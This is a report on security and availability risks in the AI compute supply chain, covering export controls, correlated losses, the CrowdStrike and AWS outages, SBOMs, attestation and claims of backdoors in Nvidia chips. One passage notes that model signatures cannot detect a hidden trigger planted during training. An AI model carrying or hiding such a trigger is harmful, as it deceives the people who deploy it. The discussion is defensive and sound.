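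As CUDA code becomes easier to translate, the work of rewriting it becomes less of a reason to stay with CUDA, but the other reasons largely remain. A company still has to test its models on the new chips, retrain its staff and find a supplier with chips to sell. If it keeps its old GPUs, it also has two sets of drivers and libraries to update. Moving part of its work to other chips reduces its dependence on Nvidia but gives attackers more software to target.

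### Interruptions without a software flaw

Customers can lose access to hardware even if nobody finds a flaw in it. If deliveries stop, the harm builds slowly because installed chips keep working, but AI companies plan for rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 35% a quarter. If all deliveries stopped for three months, capacity would end up 26% below that trend.

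In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Users would soon feel a shortage, because cloud companies would probably raise prices, limit usage or give priority to their largest customers.

TSMC has most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, where earthquakes are frequent. One in January 2025 cost the company about NT$5.3 billion (US$160 million), a small loss for its size. A blockade or a war could stop exports for much longer, and factories elsewhere could not quickly replace the lost production.

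AI chips need buildings and electricity, which are also in short supply, so a sudden increase in chip production would not immediately end a shortage. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship significantly more chips but was unsure whether customers could put them to use in time.

A vendor can also end support for products that still work. In 2025, Nvidia's CUDA 13 dropped the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, and driver branch 580 is the last to support it. Owners can keep using older software, but newer frameworks will gradually stop working with it. Once Nvidia stops updating that branch, any flaw found later will stay unfixed. Owners would then have to accept that risk or replace the hardware, and the easiest replacement for software written in CUDA is another Nvidia GPU.

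Governments can cut off supply even when the vendor wants to keep selling. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with US export rules for China, but the United States banned their export there in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China a much weaker chip, the H20, until new restrictions stopped those sales in April 2025. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. In its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products in China.

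Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), advanced AI chips need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A customer can therefore lose access to chips that it never bought or imported, even when the chips and the cloud service are working.

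### Chinese developers and Huawei's chips

Chinese AI companies have had to find an alternative to Nvidia, and the main one is Huawei. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of what Nvidia shipped.

Measured by peak 8-bit computing speed, Huawei shipped almost as much capacity in three months as Nvidia sold through the H20 in all of 2024. Analysts think Nvidia sold one million H20s that year. Each H20 has only about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so together they were worth about 150,000 H100s. This measure somewhat overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because the H20's fast memory helps it answer users' questions more quickly than its peak speed suggests. Huawei's shipments also fell far short of replacing the better Nvidia chips that Chinese companies were renting abroad.

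Changing chips also meant changing software, since Huawei's Ascend chips use Huawei's CANN platform instead of Nvidia's CUDA. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the finished model).

Inference is easier to move to new chips than training. A company can try the new chips with a small share of its users' requests and send those requests back to the old ones if something goes wrong, while one unreliable chip or slow library can delay an entire training job. By December 2026, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

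Huawei has a manufacturing problem that better software can't solve. US rules bar TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, and Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei also has limited access to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Switching to Huawei has therefore replaced dependence on Nvidia and TSMC with dependence on Huawei and SMIC, which have much less capacity.

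The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

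## How one supplier's failure becomes many organisations' loss

A US export rule can cause setbacks in the same month for every Chinese developer that rents Nvidia's chips. These are correlated losses, meaning that many organisations suffer them at once from the same cause. A faulty update or a security flaw at a shared supplier can also cause them. Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily make any one customer more likely to suffer a loss, but it makes the worst years much worse for anyone who has to cover all the customers' losses.

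### The same average with very different bad years

Suppose that each of n organisations has a probability p of suffering a loss in a given year, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. At ρ = 0, one organisation's loss has no bearing on another's. At ρ = 1, either all of them suffer a loss or none does. The number of losses has this average and variance:

*expected losses = np*

*variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

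The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of organisations that suffer a loss typically is from its average. The part before the square brackets is the variance when losses are independent, and the brackets account for the correlation between each organisation and the other n − 1. Correlation does not change the average, which is always 5 for 100 organisations that each have a 5% chance of loss.

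| Correlation (ρ) | Expected losses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

If losses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), none of the 100 organisations suffers a loss in 95 years out of 100, and all of them do in the other five, so no single year has the average of five losses.

A shared cause can matter a great deal even if it accounts for only a small part of each organisation's risk. Suppose 100 organisations share a supplier that has a 1% chance of failing and taking them all down, and each organisation's own problems bring its total risk up to 5%. The correlation between any two organisations' failures is then about 0.19, and the standard deviation of the number that fail is 9.7, more than four times what it would be if failures were independent.

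An insurer with 100 customers, each with a 5% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, would expect to pay $5 million a year whether or not the losses are correlated. To be 99% sure it can pay every claim, it needs $11 million if the losses are independent and $100 million if they are perfectly correlated. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling more policies, but this works only when losses are mostly independent. Going from 100 customers to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the share who suffer a loss from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2 if losses are independent, but only from 7.2 to 6.9 if the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.1.

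The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, has named a cloud outage as one of the main scenarios insurers should test. In *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) separately model ordinary years, in which customers' interruptions are independent, and a crisis in which one provider's failure stops all its users for the same length of time. They advise insurers to balance their policyholders across cloud providers, much as flood insurers avoid covering too many houses in one valley.

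In their model, each customer's loss also depends on its backup plan and on how long it needs to recover after the service returns. Take a company that loses $10,000 an hour during a 15-hour outage and then recovers steadily over ten hours. Without a backup, it loses $200,000, a quarter of it after the supplier has fixed the problem. A backup that starts after five hours and prevents 60% of the loss from then on reduces the total to $110,000. The backup has to be separate from the main system. When a data centre belonging to the French company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers also lost their backups, which were in the same building.

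Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish correlation among one firm's computers from correlation among different firms, which is the kind that worries insurers. A dishonest employee may damage many systems at one company but none elsewhere, so an insurer can spread that risk over many policies. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can strike many firms at once.

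Correlation can also raise the average loss, an effect the formula leaves out. Suppose five technicians each need an hour to repair a server. If 100 servers fail one at a time over a year, total downtime is 100 hours. If all 100 fail together, the last five are down for 20 hours, and total downtime is 1,050 hours.

If one bank's systems fail, people can often use another bank, but not if the other banks rely on the same failed supplier. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee regards concentration among suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of risk to the whole financial system. Individual firms may not know that they share a dependency, and none of them can remove it alone.

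*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) modelled the compromise of an AI vendor spreading through an invented banking system. The worst losses grew faster and faster as patches took longer to arrive. The paper suggests studying limits on dependence on any one vendor, like those on how much a bank can lend to one borrower. Because the banks and their connections are invented, the model shows how such a crisis could develop but not how likely it is.

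### What a second supplier changes

Suppose that each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the other, and that a failure causes a loss for all of that supplier's customers. If 100 organisations are split evenly between the two, 50 suffer a loss when one supplier fails, and all 100 do only if both fail.

| Arrangement | Chance that all suffer a loss | Chance that at least half do | Standard deviation |
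|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 use one supplier | 5% | 5% | 21.8 |
| 50 use each supplier | 0.25% | 9.75% | 15.4 |

The expected number of losses is still five. The second supplier makes a total failure 20 times less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance of a failure that affects at least half the organisations. This is usually better for society, because the organisations still working can take over some of the others' business.

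If every organisation instead uses both suppliers, and either supplier can take on the whole workload, service stops only when both fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. An organisation that divides its work evenly between them and has no spare capacity will lose half its service 9.5% of the time.

If an organisation stores the same data with two suppliers, a breach at either one exposes it. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of a breach, the data has a 9.75% chance of being exposed. Adding a second supplier can therefore harm confidentiality, even though it helps availability. An organisation can limit this harm by keeping its most sensitive data with only one supplier.

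Two attacks described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) show that a second supplier can help keep a service running but cannot undo a data theft. In 2023, a criminal group exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a secure file-transfer product, and stole data from more than 2,500 organisations, affecting about 90 million people. A second file-transfer product could not have recovered the stolen data, and it would have given attackers another way in. In 2024, ransomware at Change Healthcare delayed American insurance claims and pharmacy processing for weeks. Pharmacies with another processor ready could have kept working, but a second processor would not have protected the data of the roughly 190 million people affected.

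These figures also assume that the suppliers fail independently. If each still has a 5% risk of failure, but one percentage point of that comes from a shared component, the chance that both fail is about 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% for independent suppliers. Nvidia and AMD both rely on TSMC's factories, and several makers of inference servers had the same ShadowMQ flaw. A buyer who assumes that different brands fail independently will overestimate how much a second supplier reduces the risk.

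### The monoculture debate

Security researchers were arguing about these trade-offs long before AI companies depended on Nvidia. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk because it created a software monoculture, in which most computers run the same programs and so share the same flaws. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report, but the argument did not depend on Microsoft's code being unusually bad.

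In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Geer mainly feared a cascade, in which each computer an attacker takes over attacks others. This is easiest when all the computers are alike, because the same attack works on each one. Aucsmith, a security executive at Microsoft, replied that diversity costs money and makes systems more complicated. He wrote that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could ground every plane. His comparison also illustrates the risk, since regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019 after two crashes.

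One dispute is over how alike computers with the same software are. Bruce Schneier, who helped write *CyberInsecurity*, later found flaws in its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system differed in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. A shared product does not by itself make ρ in the formula equal to 1.

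Critics also doubted that organisations had enough diverse systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about a tenth of an organisation's computers exposed to any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three, and called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant". Schneier likewise argued that two systems are little better than one. The earlier calculation partly supports them, since a second supplier reduces the standard deviation only from 21.8 to 15.4. Reducing it to 9.7 would take five equal, independent suppliers, and few buyers of AI accelerators have five good options.

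The effect of a monoculture also depends on the type of attack. In 2007, a workshop examined the US Air Force's plan to use nearly identical software on its desktop computers. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) reported that a standard set-up would reduce configuration mistakes, because experts could prepare it carefully once, but would make attacks on programming errors worse, because every computer would have the same errors. With diverse software, however, an attacker can enter through the weakest computer and then reach the rest if the computers on the network trust one another.

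Standard set-ups prepared by experts can help users, but they can also spread configuration mistakes. NemoClaw's set-up, for example, exposed users' Ollama servers to the network.

The workshop suggested keeping one product but making each copy slightly different. For example, software can arrange its memory at random, so an attack that relies on a particular address will probably crash the program without taking control of it. This protects data but causes an outage, the reverse of the trade-off in using two suppliers. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, considered a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity a sensible defence. Randomising memory would do little against the missing password checks in several of Nvidia's newer products, because exploiting them does not depend on where data is in memory.

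More recent work also considers how attackers choose their targets. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) treats risk as the product of how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do, and concentration can affect all three. Large suppliers attract more attacks because a successful attack is more rewarding, while users of less popular products may escape attention. One model the paper cites predicts that malware writers would ignore Apple's Mac until it had about a sixth of the market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly predicts that once enough financial firms depend on the same AI model, a rational attacker will concentrate on it.

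Geer and his co-authors also cite a median cost of $77,200 for security incidents at a single organisation and $999,500, about 13 times as much, for incidents involving several. There were about eight other victims for each organisation where an incident began. Counting that organisation too, the cost per victim was only about 1.4 times that of a single-organisation incident, so most of the difference came from the number of victims. Black Kite's *The AI Vulnerability Race Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the average breach at a vendor affected 5.28 other organisations in 2025, up from 2.56 in 2024. A few very large breaches could account for much of that increase.

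### The case for a dominant supplier

A large supplier can spend more on security because it spreads the cost over more sales. A $10 million security review adds $10 to the cost of each chip for a company that sells a million, but $200 for one that sells 50,000. Smaller suppliers that compete on price may skip the review. In a model of financial infrastructure by Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), competition lowered both fees and spending on security, and could leave the system more vulnerable than a monopoly would. Customers in the model still preferred several providers, even when a monopoly would have been more secure.

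More people also look for and report flaws in popular products. Nvidia credited outside researchers with reporting 35 of the flaws in its September 2026 driver bulletin. Such reports improve security only if someone fixes the flaws, and a large company has the staff to do it. According to Black Kite, by late May 2026 Anthropic's AI model Mythos had led to the disclosure of 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of the flaws had patches. Some of the reports were recent, but many of these projects depend on volunteers who can't handle so many reports at once.

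A dominant supplier can also fix a flaw for all its customers by repairing one product, whereas the ShadowMQ flaw needed separate fixes in six projects. Users of a large cloud or security service may get the fix without doing anything. The provider can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the others, which is how large antivirus companies and email providers recognise new threats.

Geer and his co-authors accept that small firms can gain from a large supplier's security, but argue that the supplier may face enough attacks to cancel the benefit. Suppose a small firm stops 75% of attacks by itself and a large supplier stops 99.9%. If the small firm would face one attack on its own, it is safer with the supplier only if the supplier faces no more than 287, because the supplier's chance of stopping 287 attacks in a row is also about 75%. After about 4,600 attacks, that chance falls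 to 1%.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it treats every attack as an independent test. A supplier that has blocked a common attack once will usually block it again, so a million copies of one phishing email give the attacker far fewer than a million separate chances. Also, not every successful attack on a supplier reaches every customer.

The paper also argues that concentration slows repairs, citing 2019 data in which large firms took 157 days longer than small ones to patch three-quarters of their flaws. But that data covers the firms installing patches and doesn't measure how concentrated their suppliers are. More recent figures from Dikbiyik show the opposite pattern, with large companies that scan using AI fixing flaws much sooner than smaller suppliers without such tools.

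A large supplier can reduce each customer's risk while making the customers' losses coincide. Suppose 100 organisations move from their own systems to one supplier, which halves each one's risk of a loss from 5% to 2.5% but raises the correlation between their losses from 0 to 1. The expected number of organisations with a loss falls from 5 to 2.5, while the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 15.6. Each organisation has a good reason to move, but an insurer that covers all of them may be worse off. Geer acknowledged in ACM Queue that making all computers alike and making them all different each have security advantages.

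### CrowdStrike in July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks on customers' computers, partly from inside the Windows kernel. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Falcon try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, the error crashed Windows.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never looked it up and the mistake stayed hidden. CrowdStrike had also built its testing tool on the wrong assumption that the program would supply 21 items. Microsoft had certified the Falcon driver, but the faulty file was configuration data that CrowdStrike could send without a new driver release.

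Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far greater than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. A supplier's share of all computers is therefore a poor guide to the harm its failure could cause.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and soon withdrew it. Machines that came online after 05:27 were safe, according to a notice from the technology company Calian (2024). But CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) warned that some computers kept crashing before they could receive the fix. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to repair these one by one unless they could automate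 the work.

By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That was close to normal, since the number usually varies by about 1% from week to week. But the 99% includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that had recovered could have been lower.

The CrowdStrike failure is evidence against relying on a dominant supplier's ability to send every customer a fix at once. CrowdStrike could correct the file for all its customers within about 78 minutes, but it had sent them the faulty file just as quickly. Diversity of operating systems limited the damage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says Linux and macOS computers were unaffected because they did not use the file.

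Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage even without a second supplier. If CrowdStrike had sent it to a random 1% of the affected machines and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such files.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. A hidden defect in the system that manages internet addresses for its DynamoDB database left other programs unable to find the database. InfoQ (2025) reports that the problem spread to services that depend on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual machines. Customers could therefore be unable to start new GPU servers even though the GPUs themselves worked.

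Converge Digest counted more than 75 affected AWS services, among them SageMaker, which companies use to build and run AI models. Perplexity, an AI search service, also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Amazon has not published the number of customers affected.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the whole event at 14 hours and 32 minutes. The database had problems for less than three hours, but connection errors in another service continued until the following afternoon. Converge Digest reports that the event ended slightly later, about 15 hours after it started.

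| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 8.5 million Windows devices | More than 75 services in one region |
| Time to correct the original fault | About 78 minutes | Just under 3 hours |
| Time until nearly everything worked | About 10 days | About 15 hours |
| Who had to make repairs | Mostly customers | Mostly Amazon |
| What escaped | Linux and macOS computers | Many services in other regions |

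AWS recovered much sooner than CrowdStrike's customers, although Amazon took longer than CrowdStrike to correct the original fault. Amazon controlled the broken systems and could repair them itself, which supports the argument for relying on a large, expert supplier. An outage of 14.5 hours is only 0.17% of a year, and many companies running their own servers would struggle to do better, but they would seldom all fail on the same day.

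The outage was centred on one AWS region, in Northern Virginia. A customer could have avoided much of the disruption by keeping a working copy of its service in another region, without hiring a second cloud company. That protection is incomplete, because some services in other regions depend on systems in Northern Virginia, and a fault in software that AWS uses in every region could affect them all.

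### What is different for GPUs

A faulty Nvidia driver would probably spread through data centres more slowly than CrowdStrike's file did, because operators delay installing new drivers. The delay leaves known flaws unpatched, but it would also give other operators time to stop if a bad driver crashed the first servers that received it.

Operators also run different versions of the driver, sometimes several within one company. This variety limits the damage from a mistake in one new release, but it protects less against an old flaw, which several versions can share. CVE-2026-24187, for example, was in three driver branches.

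Many GPU driver flaws would be hard to use in a cascade because an attacker must first run a program on each machine. An attacker could rent space at several cloud companies, but would have to repeat the work at each. Flaws that work over a network, such as the fixed login credentials in Nvidia's Infrastructure Controller, are better suited to a rapid attack.

Recovery could be harder than after either outage if the problem were in the GPU itself. Nvidia can't remove a physical weakness from memory cells, and customers can't quickly move software built on CUDA to other chips or find enough of them. They might have to accept a protection that slows every GPU, such as error correction, which slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. If all Nvidia's accelerators, which provide about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, suddenly lost that much speed, the total would fall by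 2% to 6%. Many data-centre GPUs already use error correction, so this only illustrates how a repair could itself reduce many organisations' computing capacity at once.

The attack on NHN Cloud through Nvidia driver flaws was one of two incidents in late 2026 that partly resembled a failure across many organisations. It may have harmed many of NHN Cloud's customers, but it involved only one provider, so it does not show the same flaw causing losses across several clouds.

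Nvidia's gaming driver 621.24 wrote too much data to users' disks. This was more like the CrowdStrike failure because an ordinary update carried the fault to many separate customers, though it was much less serious because the computers kept working. A similar fault in a data-centre driver could spread to many companies before anyone noticed, because there would be no crashes to alert operators who had not yet installed it.

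## How the security of an AI supply chain is assessed

An operator can prepare for a faulty driver or a failing supplier only if it knows what it runs and who provides it. Assessing a supply chain takes six steps, and the tools used at each step miss different things.

| Step | Instruments | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | SBOMs and their extensions for AI | Code, packages, model files | A machine-readable inventory | Copied code, drivers on the host |
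| Trace their origin | Signatures, build records, hardware attestation | Files, build systems, firmware | Evidence of who made a file and whether it has changed | Flaws in genuine products |
| Judge each supplier | Questionnaires, audits, outside scans | Answers, documents, internet-facing systems | A rating or a list of weaknesses | Undeclared practices, internal systems |
| Find shared dependencies | Registers of contracts | Many firms' lists of suppliers | A map of common suppliers | Suppliers several steps away |
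| Estimate consequences | Impact analysis | Length of outage, data at risk, substitutes | Likely and worst losses | Failures nobody has imagined |
| Monitor | Advisories, reports of attacks | New flaws, the inventory | Warnings about affected systems | Flaws nobody has reported |

### Listing the components

When a flaw becomes public, a company has to find out which of its systems contain the faulty code. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. A company with an SBOM can search it immediately instead of writing to every supplier.

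CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with partners from 13 other countries, sets out what a list of software components should contain. Each component needs a name, version, producer, licence and hash (a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file). The list should also cover the components inside other components, and its author should state whether any missing detail is unknown or deliberately withheld.

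CISA wants customers to be able to rule out a new flaw if the affected component is not on a product's software bill of materials (SBOM). Current tools can't support that conclusion. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular SBOM generators on six programming languages. The tools found packages installed through a package manager, but missed almost all components added when a program is built or run.

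Copied code is another gap, and the ShadowMQ flaw spread partly through copying. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 were copied and pasted. One of the five generators was Trivy, the scanner through which TeamPCP reached LiteLLM, so a tool that lists components can itself be a weak point in the supply chain.

GPU drivers are easy to overlook because a software bill of materials (SBOM) made from a container image can't show which driver version the container will use. The driver belongs to the host, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects it only when the container starts. The operator therefore needs a separate inventory of its hosts.

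A software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI model needs more information than one for ordinary software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines for an "SBOM for AI". The fields for a model include its producer, a hash of its weights, its training methods and any earlier model it came from. Those for a dataset include its origin, licence and sensitivity. The hardware field is only a link to a separate hardware list, if one exists, so an SBOM could follow the guidelines without naming the GPU.

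Much of this information is missing from public models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. That score is inflated, because 20 of the points are for basic format fields that the tool always fills in, and it doesn't measure whether the information is true. Only 39% of the bills of materials named a dataset, and the average score for model documentation, which includes limitations and safety risks, was 19.5%.

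The two main software bill of materials (SBOM) formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited because many developers don't know about them and the tools are immature. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that the formats had no explicit place for some security evidence, such as the rules for loading a model. Those rules can determine whether a pickle file runs an attacker's code, so an SBOM that looks complete may still omit critical security information.

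Even a correct list of a product's software components produces false alarms, because a product may contain a faulty library without using the faulty part. Suppliers can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement on whether a flaw affects their product. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports that participants at a meeting of US government software specialists were wary of these statements because large suppliers benefit from declaring themselves unaffected. Several wanted a public record of statements that had proved wrong.

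Nvidia says that since October 2026 it has published security bulletins on GitHub in CSAF, a format that programs can read, and that it plans to cover more products over time. A customer with an accurate list of its driver versions can automatically check them against the bulletins.

### Tracing where components came from

A publisher can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed. The check doesn't show whether the file was safe when the publisher signed it.

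A signed build record also identifies the source code and build system that produced the file. The attackers uploaded the two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM had normally published build records and customers had required them, the customers' installers could have rejected both versions.

Build records offer less protection if attackers control the build system. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added malicious code to the company's network-management software during the build. SolarWinds then signed the software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

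Publishers can sign models too. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025. A signature protects customers if someone replaces the weights after publication, but not if someone planted a hidden trigger during training. Erfan and colleagues describe systems that also record the training. One signs a list of the datasets and settings as training proceeds, and others use protected hardware to certify which datasets and settings were used. A customer can then confirm which data the developer used, but still has to judge whether the data was trustworthy.

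Hardware attestation applies the same idea to a GPU. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a key unique to that chip, and the customer compares the measurements with values published by the vendor. A match shows that the firmware is genuine, but genuine firmware can have flaws, so customers must also reject versions known to be flawed. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge some attestations.

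### Questionnaires, audits and NIST's guidance

NIST's main guide to supply-chain security, SP 800-161, advises organisations to begin with the systems whose failure would do the most harm. It then advises them to set security requirements for the suppliers of those systems, write these into contracts and keep checking that the suppliers meet them. NIST revised the guide in 2022 and updated it in 2024. The guide provides a method for managing suppliers, but not a score for comparing them.

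In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It extends supply-chain checks to models and training data. A hospital or bank can use it as a checklist, but a supplier that claims to follow it has not met a finished standard.

The cheapest way to check a supplier is to send a questionnaire. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* argues that questionnaires miss "shadow AI", such as an employee giving customers' data to a chatbot without permission. The criticism is fair, but the scans that Black Kite sells as a remedy also miss this kind of use. They may find an AI server that a supplier has left exposed to the internet, but they can't detect what an employee types into another company's website.

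Auditors examine documents, interview staff and test samples of records. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, which many cloud companies provide, covers whether a supplier's controls worked over a period of months. Customers still have to check that the report includes the service they use and find out what has changed since the period ended.

A large bank may be able to demand its own inspection, but a small customer usually has to accept the standard report. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, warns that customers may lack the bargaining power and technical access to check companies further up the chain. Suppliers can reply that they are only one part of the chain.

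Customers can easily check whether a supplier accepts reports of security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for such reports, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. A vendor without a channel may have no CVE records because researchers have nowhere to send their findings, and it would then look safer than Nvidia in a ranking by CVE count.

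### What an outside scan can and cannot see

In November 2026, Black Kite published a survey of 18,160 companies with AI at the core of their products. Black Kite scanned the companies over the internet, without access to their internal systems. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 34.2% of them, or about 6,200, had at least one critical unpatched flaw.

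That percentage is based on apparent flaws, because Black Kite identifies a program's version and looks up known flaws in that version without testing whether an attacker could exploit them. If a supplier repairs an old version without changing its version number, the scan may flag flaws that have already been fixed.

Black Kite checked one flaw more closely. Rapid Reset lets an attacker overload a web server, but only if the server has a feature called HTTP/2 turned on. Version numbers suggested that 2,902 companies were exposed. Direct tests gave these results:

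| Result | Companies | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 963 | 33% |
| Feature turned off | 1,059 | 36% |
| Impossible to check | 880 | 30% |

Black Kite could check 2,022 companies, and 48% of them were exposed. If about half of all the companies flagged for critical flaws were false alarms, the 34.2% figure would fall to roughly 16%. That estimate is probably too low, because many flaws don't depend on an optional feature, and a company with several flags is more likely to have at least one real flaw. The comparison shows how large the error could be, but Black Kite hasn't described a similar test for the other flaws.

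Rapid Reset also inflated the share of companies with a flaw in the KEV catalogue, which falls from 9.8% to 5.5% without it. An attacker can use Rapid Reset to take a service offline but not to steal data, so the lower figure is more relevant to a customer worried mainly about confidentiality.

Large companies look worse in some scans simply because they have more to find. Black Kite looked for employees' logins in data stolen by malware over the previous 90 days. It found them at 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer employees and 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000. Suppose a company with ten employees has a 1.7% chance of appearing in the data, or about 0.17% per employee. With the same risk per employee, a company of 400 people would have this chance:

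*chance of at least one stolen login = 1 − (1 − 0.0017)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 49%*

The number of employees could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the larger companies are no more careless. A vendor's CVE count has the same problem.

External scans also miss serious weaknesses. Black Kite could not see GPU drivers, malicious packages, inference servers on private networks, or how well a cloud company separates its customers from one another. A company with no flags could therefore be in more danger than one with several.

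Ferhat Dikbiyik, who leads Black Kite's research, calls a version match "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". But according to Hinton, some insurers refuse to cover companies whose Black Kite score is below a threshold. That is a heavy consequence for unconfirmed findings, and a supplier should at least have the chance to show that a flagged flaw isn't real.

Scans are more useful for finding AI services that should not be public. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the amount of AI-related infrastructure exposed to the internet rose by 63% in nine months. According to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses that accept requests), and only 2% had a login check at the web-server level. Some of the others may have been deliberately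 public or have asked for a password later, but an operator that finds its own private server among them can fix the problem the same day.

### Suppliers that might act against their customers

Signatures and attestation depend on the customer trusting the company that holds the keys. They can confirm that firmware came from Nvidia, but they can't rule out that Nvidia hid a function in it.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such functions.

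Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, also said that chips shouldn't have them, because hackers could discover and misuse any secret control. This is a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it doesn't prove that none exists. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors and runs firmware that outsiders can't fully inspect, so even a thorough search might miss a well-hidden function.

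Both sides also had other interests. The US government had just said it would let Nvidia resume H20 sales, while China wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips. A cautious customer can reduce the risk without settling the dispute by blocking a GPU server's connections to the outside world. This makes remote commands and secret transmissions much harder, but it would not stop a function that runs on a timer.

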